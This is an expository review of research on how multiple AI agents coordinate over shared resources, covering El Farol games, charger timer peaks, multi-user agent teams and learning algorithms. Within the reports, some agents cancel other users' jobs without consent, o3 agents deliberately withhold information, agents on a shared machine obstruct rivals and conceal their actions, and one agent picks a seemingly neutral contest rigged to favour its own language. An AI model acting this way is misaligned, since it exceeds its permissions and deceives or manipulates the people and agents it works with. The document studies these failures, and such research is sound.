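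With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compared these results with agents that each request the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. These agents would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds in this game, and in 25.9% with three agents and a capacity of one.

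This baseline suits an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but the agents had a different goal. Suppose an agent correctly believes that each of its three rivals requests with probability one half. It wins by requesting if at most one rival requests, which happens half the time, and by holding back only if all three request, which happens an eighth of the time. Its best response is therefore to request in every round, unlike the baseline players.

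A fairer comparison for self-interested agents is the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium, in which all agents request with the same probability and none can gain by changing it. If $X$ is the number of other agents that request and $C$ is the capacity, requesting wins when $X \le C-1$ and holding back wins when $X \ge C+1$. (If exactly $C$ others request, the agent loses either way.) In equilibrium the two chances must be equal. For three agents and a capacity of one,

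$$(1-p)^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac12,$$

and the chance of at least two requests is $3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 50\%$. For four agents and a capacity of two,

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3, \qquad \text{or} \quad p^3 - 3p^2 + 1 = 0,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.653$. The chance of at least three requests is then $4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 56.8\%$.

| Game | Overload if average demand equals capacity | Overload in the symmetric equilibrium | Overload among language models |
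|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, capacity 1 | 25.9% | 50% | 25% to 89%, depending on the personality assigned |
| 4 agents, capacity 2 | 31.25% | 56.8% | 53.8% (smaller), 72.5% (larger) |

The smaller models did slightly better than self-interested agents with accurate beliefs would have done, so self-interest alone can explain their overloads. The larger models were about 41 percentage points above Mori and Johnson's baseline. Self-interest with accurate beliefs would account for nearly 26 of those points. Poor modelling of the other agents, correlated decisions and the wording of the prompts could together account for at most the remaining 16.

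Even those 16 points are not proof that the agents misjudged one another, because the game has other equilibria. Suppose that two agents always request, one never does, and the fourth requests 72.5% of the time. The fourth agent loses whatever it does, and none of the other three can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an overload in 72.5% of rounds. Finding out whether the agents were responding badly would require counting how often the opposite choice would have won.

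Correlation alone cannot explain the larger models' result either. With a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that average demand was at least $3 \times 0.725 = 2.175$. The agents requested more on average than the resource could supply, and their requests may also have been correlated.

The three-agent games show this more clearly. Mori and Johnson used a sentence or two of the prompt to give all three agents the same personality. Cautious agents caused an overload in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. The researchers' measure of diversity was close to its maximum in all four cases, so the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Three agents that each independently requested the resource about 80% of the time would produce the optimists' result.

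This is also the study's best evidence of agents failing to allow for others. If an optimist's two rivals each request 80% of the time, it wins about 64% of rounds by holding back and 4% by requesting. It could have learned this from the attendance figures, yet it kept requesting. But the researchers had given the optimists their wrong model of the others by writing "You expect the bar won't be too crowded" in the prompt, and experience did not correct it.

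The comparison of larger and smaller models is weak because the 43 runs also differed in personalities, in length (from 30 to 100 rounds) and in whether the software flipped 15% of the agents' choices at random. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they give no margins of error. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. They put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models into a cluster whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. If those were the runs with a 72.5% overload rate, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

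The researchers call such clusters "tribes". They created them by grouping 154 agents from all the runs by their behavior, so two members of a tribe may never have played in the same game.

Self-interest also explains much of another El Farol result. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play for 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if fewer than seven went and −2 otherwise, while one that stayed at home always scored 1. The group's total score, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 when agents knew only the previous attendance and their own history. It fell to 125 when they could also see what every other agent had done.

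In the symmetric equilibrium, going is worth as much as staying at home, so each agent earns 1 a round on average and the group earns about 128 in total. The fully informed agents therefore earned about what self-interested agents with accurate beliefs would earn, and the less informed ones earned more. Both groups earned far less than the 821 they would have earned if exactly six agents had gone every time.

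### Five levels of sophistication

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) also claims that smarter agents make overloads worse. The study used the same payoffs, with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The agents ran on old and very small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, chosen to represent software that could run inside a car or a medical device.

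The models did not reason about the game. Each received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of all the digits that would fit within it. If that sum is $x$, an agent with disposition $d$ requested the resource with probability

$$d\,x + (1-d)(1-x).$$

An agent with $d = 1$ follows its model's forecast, and one with $d = 0$ does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels:

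| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips, weighted to capacity divided by agents |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to wins and losses |
| 3 | Different models, all following their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, with agents that also join and leave groups |

When capacity was less than half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When capacity was at least four, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, with overloads falling towards zero. The reversal came when capacity was about half the number of agents. Johnson attributes it to the size of the groups at level 5, where agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. A group of three overloads a resource that serves two but not one that serves four.

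Much of the reversal may have a simpler cause. At levels 4 and 5, the seven dispositions started out evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so their average was one half. If the models make the same forecast, the average probability of a request is then $x/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1/2$, whatever the forecast and whatever the capacity. Johnson does report that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four agents when capacity rose. Fair coins would produce similar demand, and their overload rates are easy to calculate:

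| Capacity, with seven agents | Overload with coins weighted to capacity/agents (level 1) | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, at a ratio of about 0.5, although neither kind of coin is more sophisticated than the other. At a capacity of one, Johnson's level-5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. Level 1 does well when capacity is scarce because its coins are already weighted to produce the right average demand. It has more overloads when capacity is plentiful because it uses more of the resource.

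Groups had some effect of their own. In games with 15 agents, the overload rate was 11.9 percentage points lower at level 5 than at level 4 when the ratio was 0.40, and 8.9 points higher when it was 0.67. But Johnson programmed group formation as a separate layer, with rules for when an agent's loyalty ran out and which group it would join next. He leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

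Johnson also found that some agents benefited from the crowding. At a capacity of one, the level-5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds. Nobody can win by requesting the resource during an overload, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by correctly predicting an overload and going without the resource.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars identical cheap software. That advice holds only if the software decides at random, with a suitable probability, whether each car goes to charge. Without randomness, all seven cars would go at the same time.

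### Agents that think of the same thing

Larger models can make very similar choices. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". They could have picked almost any name and had no reason to want the same one. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that agents with the same model and similar context often do the same thing where people would do many different things.

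A better theory of mind would not necessarily have helped. An agent that realises its copies will also think of "mvp-game-loop" might switch to its second choice, but every copy that has the same thought will switch to it too. Predicting a copy can fail even when identical agents all need to pick the same target. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), when several targets are equally obvious, the prediction only reproduces the predictor's own uncertainty about which to take, so the agents split up. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that when agents have to choose differently but are identical, see the same things and have no central controller, they cannot get the best payoff unless something random separates them.

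In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in single-round games, telling each model that it was playing against a copy of itself. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible joint result. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, did well when the copies had to make the same choice but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given Luna a way to divide the roles.

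Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. A single program would need about 22 hours to send that many at that rate, so a modest number of agents can flood a queue quickly.

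Anthropic presents the flood as another result of agents behaving alike, which is probably part of the explanation. Unlike the choice of a branch name, the queue also put the agents' interests in conflict. If asking more often improves an agent's chances, it should keep asking even when it knows the others are doing the same, just as retailers inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. An agent that could predict its rivals' behavior perfectly might have polled even faster. Different agents with the same incentive could also have flooded the queue.

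### Cars that start charging together

Many electricity companies charge less for power at night to move demand away from the early evening. This has created a similar crowd, because drivers set their cars to start charging when the cheaper rate begins. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes the resulting surge in demand, or "timer peak", which several utilities had seen in trials.

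Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured the effect in a field experiment. The cheaper rate moved charging into off-peak hours, but it created new and larger peaks there, which exceeded the capacity of local equipment more often. In *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, Rowland uses British smart-meter data from homes with electric cars and reports an overnight peak about four times the size of the early-evening one. Rowland attributes the timing partly to convenience and partly to tariffs.

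If the price is the same at midnight and at three in the morning, these drivers have no financial reason to change their timers, even if they foresee the midnight peak. They save nothing by waiting, and they don't pay for the strain on the local transformer. At El Farol, by contrast, everyone who joins the crowd has a worse evening, so better forecasts could change what drinkers do.

Britain dealt with part of the problem by regulating charge points. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require those sold for homes and workplaces to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, at each relevant switching time. The charge points must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable.

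Suppose 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each have timers set for midnight. Without a random delay, demand jumps by 7,000 kilowatts. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 12 kilowatts a second, which gives the grid time to adjust. But if every car needs three hours, all 1,000 are still charging together at ten past twelve, so the peak is as high as before. If the cars started at random times over five hours, no more than about 600 would be charging at once. In the field experiment, Bailey and colleagues found that central control of the charging times solved the problem and that drivers tolerated it well.

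### Why randomising needs no model of the others

A random delay works even though the chargers have no information about their neighbours. Independent draws make $\rho$ zero in the variance formula, so only chance swings remain, and these mostly cancel in a large group. Each agent needs only the capacity, the number of agents and a source of randomness that the others don't share. It doesn't have to guess what the others believe or how many steps ahead they reason.

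Suppose 1,000 agents share a resource with 600 places, and each independently requests a place with a probability of 0.57. Average demand is 570, with a standard deviation of about 16, so overloads occur in fewer than 3% of rounds and only about 5% of the places stay empty. Small groups leave a much larger share of capacity unused. With four agents and two places, each agent can request a place only about 20% of the time if overloads are to stay below 3%, which leaves 60% of the capacity unused. Four agents that could agree to take turns would fill both places every time.

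Language models told to choose at random do not reliably make independent choices. When Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected by chance. When the prompt instead gave each agent its own random number between 0 and 1, the agents took part if the number was below a third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 cases. Mori and Johnson similarly propose having a language model set the probability and ordinary software make the draw.

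Agents that randomise don't need to predict one another, but they may still be tempted to cheat. In the game with four agents and two places, an agent whose rivals all flip fair coins does best by requesting every time, and this becomes clearer to it the better it understands them. Car owners have little reason to get around a ten-minute delay, since a car that starts charging at ten past twelve is still full by morning. But an agent in a job queue may lose its place by waiting, so the queue would have to enforce the delay.

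## AI agents that share code, machines and budgets

Random delays work for car chargers because it hardly matters which car charges first. When agents share a software release or a clinic's calendar, some requests are far more important than others, and a random delay is as likely to postpone an urgent security fix as a change to a tutorial. Somebody has to compare the requests, which is hard when each agent works for a different user.

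*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much groups lose this way in four simulated environments. It compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

| Shared resource | Agents in a team | Score | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
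| Overnight computing budget | 4 to 16 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Testing time before a software release | 4 | Value of merged code changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 17 to 52 | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Food order or group booking | 4 to 16 | Runs that honoured one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

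The single agent serves as a baseline. A team might score poorly because its members decide separately, or because the task is too hard for the model. If one agent with the same model, requests and limits does better, the difference must come from dividing the work. In the budget environment, the single Opus 5 agent fell 36 points short of the best possible result. The team scored another 34 points lower, and only those 34 points were due to dividing the work.

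However, dividing the work changes several things at once. The single agent handles everybody's requests and never waits for a message from another agent. The comparison therefore measures the total performance loss from separate decisions, including any caused by conflicting interests and delays. It may also overstate the loss in the clinic, because the researchers had kept only scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle. The fixes they tried reveal more about what went wrong.

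Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. Few groups can afford to repeat the work, because running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that language models process).

### A budget that nobody cuts

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that together need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and, if nobody intervenes, use up the budget in a little over five hours. Most are about a third done by then, and at least 91 never finish.

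The users' interests conflict less than they appear to from these numbers. Nadia needs her 40 jobs for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten for a research paper, but the later ones add less. Omar's 40 are routine checks, and he says to drop as many as necessary. Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would use 99 million tokens.

But if only Rosa's agent holds back its jobs, the remaining jobs need 198 million tokens and run out of budget halfway. If Omar's agent also holds back, they need 126 million and still run out before any of them finishes. Nobody gains unless Viktor's agent cuts its jobs too. An agent that expects the others to do nothing therefore has little reason to hold back first, even if its user would happily wait.

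Many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Any agent could also cancel another user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, which would make sense if the main problem was that nobody was cutting back.

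Adding a team leader raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points in every version that Paliskara and colleagues tried. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the leaders' teams of four and eight beat the single agent. That comparison is a little unfair, because every leader was told to put the budget where it did the most good per token, while the single agent was told to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also removed nearly half of Sonnet 5's runs in one of the best-performing versions.

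Agents with a leader don't need to predict one another. If Rosa's agent and Omar's are both told to follow the same plan, hers doesn't have to guess whether his will give way.

### A leader who does not know the priorities

In the release environment, four agents each had to repair a code change, have it tested and merge it before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on a single test machine, and only 105 were available. One change closed a security hole that customers had already reported, while another mattered mainly for a tutorial planned for later in the month. Every agent had instructions in its notes to merge the most valuable set of changes and let the least critical one miss the deadline, but only the single agent started with all four users' reasons for their changes.

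Across the three release scenarios, the teams merged the more valuable of two changes first in 19 to 49% of cases, compared with about half for a random order. The single agent did so in 97 to 100%. The next table shows how much of the best possible value each version achieved in the hardest scenario.

| Version | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
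| Team with a leader, no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, and that the last change is out | 83% | 95% |
| The same, with a leader | 95% | 96% |

A leader alone made matters worse, because it added another participant without settling which change mattered least. Telling the agents the order of priority helped much more. This resembles the test of correcting agents' beliefs, since each agent learned how its work ranked against the others'. But the message also told lower-ranked agents to give way, so it changed their instructions too. Each of the last three rows rests on four or five runs per model, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

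### Messages sent but not read

In one of the food orders, four colleagues share a limit of 92 dollars. Darius has coeliac disease, and in his notes he asks the team not to spend money on a certified gluten-free main course for him, because two gluten-free side dishes are enough. If the team does as he asks, the order comes to 91.90 dollars. At first only Darius's agent can read the notes, so it has to tell the others.

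The agents usually passed such requests on. Across the four models, the request was in the mailbox of the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs, but it had reached that agent's context, the text it works from when it acts, in only 47 to 67%. New messages waited until an agent finished its current turn, so it could place the order before seeing the request. Teams honoured the request in 56 to 68% of runs when the ordering agent had seen it and in 19 to 36% when it hadn't.

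So a large part of this loss came from delay, due partly to how the software delivered messages. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs by Claude teams, adding a software rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. When the runs were repeated without it, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the rule accounts for only part of the improvement. Letting only a leader place the order, which had worked so well with the budget, made no real difference here.

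Written house rules helped less than the single agent did. The rules included waiting until everyone had something in the order and asking before changing another person's items. Success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Even with these rules, over 90% of the changes that went against the request and affected another person's items came before that person's agent had sent any message.

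The same gap between knowing and acting appears at the clinic. Dennis, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones to move a routine blood test. Later his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions to a different agent that Dennis has started an antibiotic. According to his chart, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Only the two calls together make his case urgent.

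GPT-5.6 Sol's teams did worse than a single agent mostly because the facts were scattered in this way. The teams succeeded with 93% of patients who gave all the facts in one call, compared with 97% for a single agent, but with only 57% of patients whose facts came in several calls, compared with 93%. Opus 5's teams trailed a single agent by 12 to 14 points whether or not the facts were scattered. When Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, the last agent to act already had every relevant fact in 57% of cases. It often booked a later day because it didn't move a routine appointment to make room.

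Opus 5's clinic teams even did better when they couldn't message one another but still had shared notes and a shared calendar, succeeding with 81% of patients instead of 70% in the runs that allowed a comparison. Better instructions helped far more than messaging did, with three different sets raising Opus 5's success rate to between 94% and 95%. The only rule common to all three was not to put off an urgent patient without trying to take a routine slot. That rule is mostly about booking, and an agent could follow it without predicting what others would do.

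### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents hardly need to predict one another. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of the pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Requesting and sending are free, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. All ten have instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

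The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so the group should finish about $10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$ tasks. A script that followed this policy finished 204.

To find out why language models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests and the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, as percentages of the script's 204 tasks.

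| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it could rely on colleagues to answer its requests, but very badly when it had to answer theirs. An o3 agent with an incoming request knew which piece its colleague needed, had that piece, and had instructions to help the group. Correcting its beliefs about its colleagues could hardly have given it more useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at making them and at submitting finished tasks.

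The agents' private notes suggest that some of the withholding was deliberate. Explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it appeared in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents kept any information they sent, so this one may have misunderstood the rules, whether or not it also wanted an advantage.

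Withholding doesn't explain every low score in the middle column. o3-mini answered 95% of requests when the agents did everything themselves, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests instead. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in each round, and the agents may have coped badly with so many messages.

The study found no reliable link between a model's general capability and its score. The correlation across eight models was 0.16, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that capability makes no difference. There is much clearer evidence that a more capable model can do worse than a weaker related model, since o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini. All eight models were designed in 2025 or earlier, and later ones may share more readily.

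Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best policy raised it by 83%. GPT-5 mini's output rose more with the policy (99%) than with the payment (75%), even though the model had seemed able to play but unwilling to share. The payment gives an agent a reason to share without telling it anything about the others, and the policy turns a vague goal into steps. Either can get an agent to act on a request it already understands.

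### Staying out of one another's files

Agents that write software together usually have the same goal, but they can still spoil one another's work by changing the same code. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two related features to pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Among other mistakes, agents misjudged their partners' plans and overwrote changes that they thought would merge cleanly.

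Newer models with a clear hierarchy do better, though the team may still not be worth its cost. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a lead agent could hand parts of a programming task to others. Teams using GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and their scores differed significantly in only one of four comparisons. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a game with teams of 3 to 20 agents, and the best model completed 52% of tasks. Agents lost track of shared plans and confused their roles. The tasks needed agents with different abilities, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure came from teamwork and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

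In some work, agents barely need to coordinate. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and share what they learned on a forum. These agents found about as many flaws per token as agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone, in the areas both groups searched. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't ruin the other agents' searches.

Anthropic then set a task in which the parts depended on one another. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which the team could merge into the main program.

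As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of what they proposed.

Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. If $a_{if}$ is the share of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote, the agent's code-sharing score is

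$$\frac{\sum_f a_{if}\,(1-a_{if})}{\sum_f a_{if}}.$$

An agent that writes all of its files alone scores 0. One that writes 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and if five agents each write a fifth of every file, each scores 0.8. The median score was low for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, whose agents avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a fair amount of code and merged most of its changes.

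Whether avoiding shared files counts as coordination depends on why the agents work in separate ones. Human programmers often give each part of a program to a different person. If agents agree on such a division, and on how the parts will fit together, they have taken one another into account before writing any code. An agent that starts a new file just because the shared ones cause trouble avoids the other agents without learning what they need. The two measures don't distinguish between these cases, and 80 agents that wrote 80 unrelated programs would score very well on merging.

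The finished games don't settle the question because they were all bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces made no sense to players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination might not have fixed. A task that required changing many agents' files at once would be a better test, because no agent could complete it by avoiding the others.

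Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, whereas leaders brought large gains in the budget environment. A possible reason is that agents with a budget had to choose between jobs, which a leader could rank, while agents building the game had to agree on thousands of small details about how pieces of code should fit together. The identical branch names that showed how alike the agents' choices could be came from the same project.

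### Three languages for one program

Agents can't avoid interfering with one another when their instructions require them to change the same thing. In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite a program, each in a different new language. The copies worked on the same machine for up to four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed.

Each agent saw its work disappear as another replaced it. All the models Anthropic tested soon concluded that the others were impeding them on purpose. They obstructed the others' work and protected their own, sometimes by concealing what they were doing. Their conclusion was wrong, since every agent was making the same kind of change for the same kind of reason. An agent might have guessed this if it had asked what instructions would make it behave as the others did.

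The mistake was also hard to undo. Once an agent starts to obstruct its rivals, their belief that somebody is working against them becomes true, and it becomes reasonable for them to defend themselves.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted the endings into four groups: one side won by force, all but one agent gave up, all the agents agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, undid what they had done to obstruct one another, and asked a person to decide.

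Anthropic suspects that this depends partly on whether a model considers what others want and foresees how they will react. It says the worst escalation occurred because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. This explanation fits the order of the results, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, including how willing they are to stop and ask a person for help. The Mythos models often shut the others out before making peace, so the 98% includes some episodes that one agent had first won by force.

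Even if the agents had understood one another perfectly, they would still have been in conflict, because the program could end up in only one language. Telling all three agents about one another's instructions at the start would show how much of the fighting came from the mistaken belief in sabotage. Any remaining fighting would come from incompatible goals, or from agents that understood the conflict and still preferred to win.

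Some Mythos 5 agents settled which programming language to use by holding a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It understood its rivals well enough to get their agreement, and it won. The others then gave up the languages their instructions had called for.

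## Experiments that make agents model or inform one another

In most of the cases so far, researchers saw a group do badly and then tried to find out whether its members had misjudged one another. In other experiments, researchers give agents a way to predict their partners, or extra information about them, and measure whether the outcome improves. The results are mixed, and in a few experiments a better model of the partner left both agents worse off.

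### Learning beside another learner

A program that learns by trial and error doesn't need to know that other agents exist. It keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action $a$ earns, and after every try it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ it has just received:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a))$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If a program is working alone, its estimates settle on the true averages as long as it keeps trying every action and $\lambda$ shrinks slowly. But when another program is learning alongside it, the true averages themselves change.

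Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this in games where two agents always receive the same reward, so their interests cannot conflict. The table shows what each agent earns in one of these games.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 | Average if B plays at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
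| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

At first both agents try actions at random, and action 3 looks best to each, so they settle on it and earn 5. B then discovers that action 2 earns 6 against A's action 3, and once B has switched, A discovers that its own action 2 earns 7. They stay at 7 because reaching 11 would require both to switch to action 1 at the same moment, and an agent that switches alone loses 30.

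A's action 2 was worth −7.7 on average at the start, 0 while B played 3, and 7 after B changed its action. Each estimate was correct when A made it, and the rules of the game stayed the same throughout. When two agents learn together like this, each one changes its behaviour as it learns, which changes the values the other is trying to estimate.

Claus and Boutilier compared this independent learner with a joint-action learner, which records the reward for every combination of actions and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. The joint-action learner has much more information, but it coordinated only slightly sooner in a simple matching game. It evaluates each of its own actions by averaging the rewards, weighted by how often its partner has chosen each action. The result is almost the same average that the independent learner finds by trial and error.

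The counts can also slow A's response to a change in B's behavior. Suppose B has played action 3 a thousand times before it switches to 2. Based on A's record, action 2 becomes the better choice only after B has played 2 in more than five-sixths of all rounds, which takes over 5,000 more rounds. If A counted only the last ten rounds, nine rounds of action 2 would be enough.

In another of their games, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and two mismatches incur a penalty. Against a partner that chooses at random, the risky actions are worse on average than the safe one once the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 100, the agents almost always settle for the reward of 2.

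A change in how the agents explored solved this, at least in preliminary tests with a penalty of 10. Each agent favoured actions that could pay well, in proportion to how likely its partner seemed to match them, and the pair earned the payoff of 10 every time. Favouring high possible payoffs alone failed, because the game has two ways to earn 10 and the agents couldn't settle on one. Modelling the partner therefore helped once the agents used the model to decide which risks to take, even though their payoffs were unchanged and they sent no messages.

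### Allowing for what the other agent will learn

A joint-action learner looks at what its partner has done. LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, looks at what the partner is about to learn. In Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the numbers $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ determine how two agents play, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the rewards they can expect. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ in whatever direction raises $V^1$ while $\theta^2$ stays fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise the reward it will get after its partner has taken one naive learning step. Its own step is

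$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first term is the naive step. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in its partner's play by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

The main test was an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Two naive learners ended up betraying each other and lost 1.99 points a round, while two LOLA learners lost 1.04. LOLA learners played in line with tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for naive learners.

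In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) predicts how the other player's strategy will change as it learns. Predicting only the other player's next move would not help. If agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal, its partner's next learning step leads towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. Both agents cared only about their own reward and sent no messages, so they cooperated because each anticipated how the other would learn.

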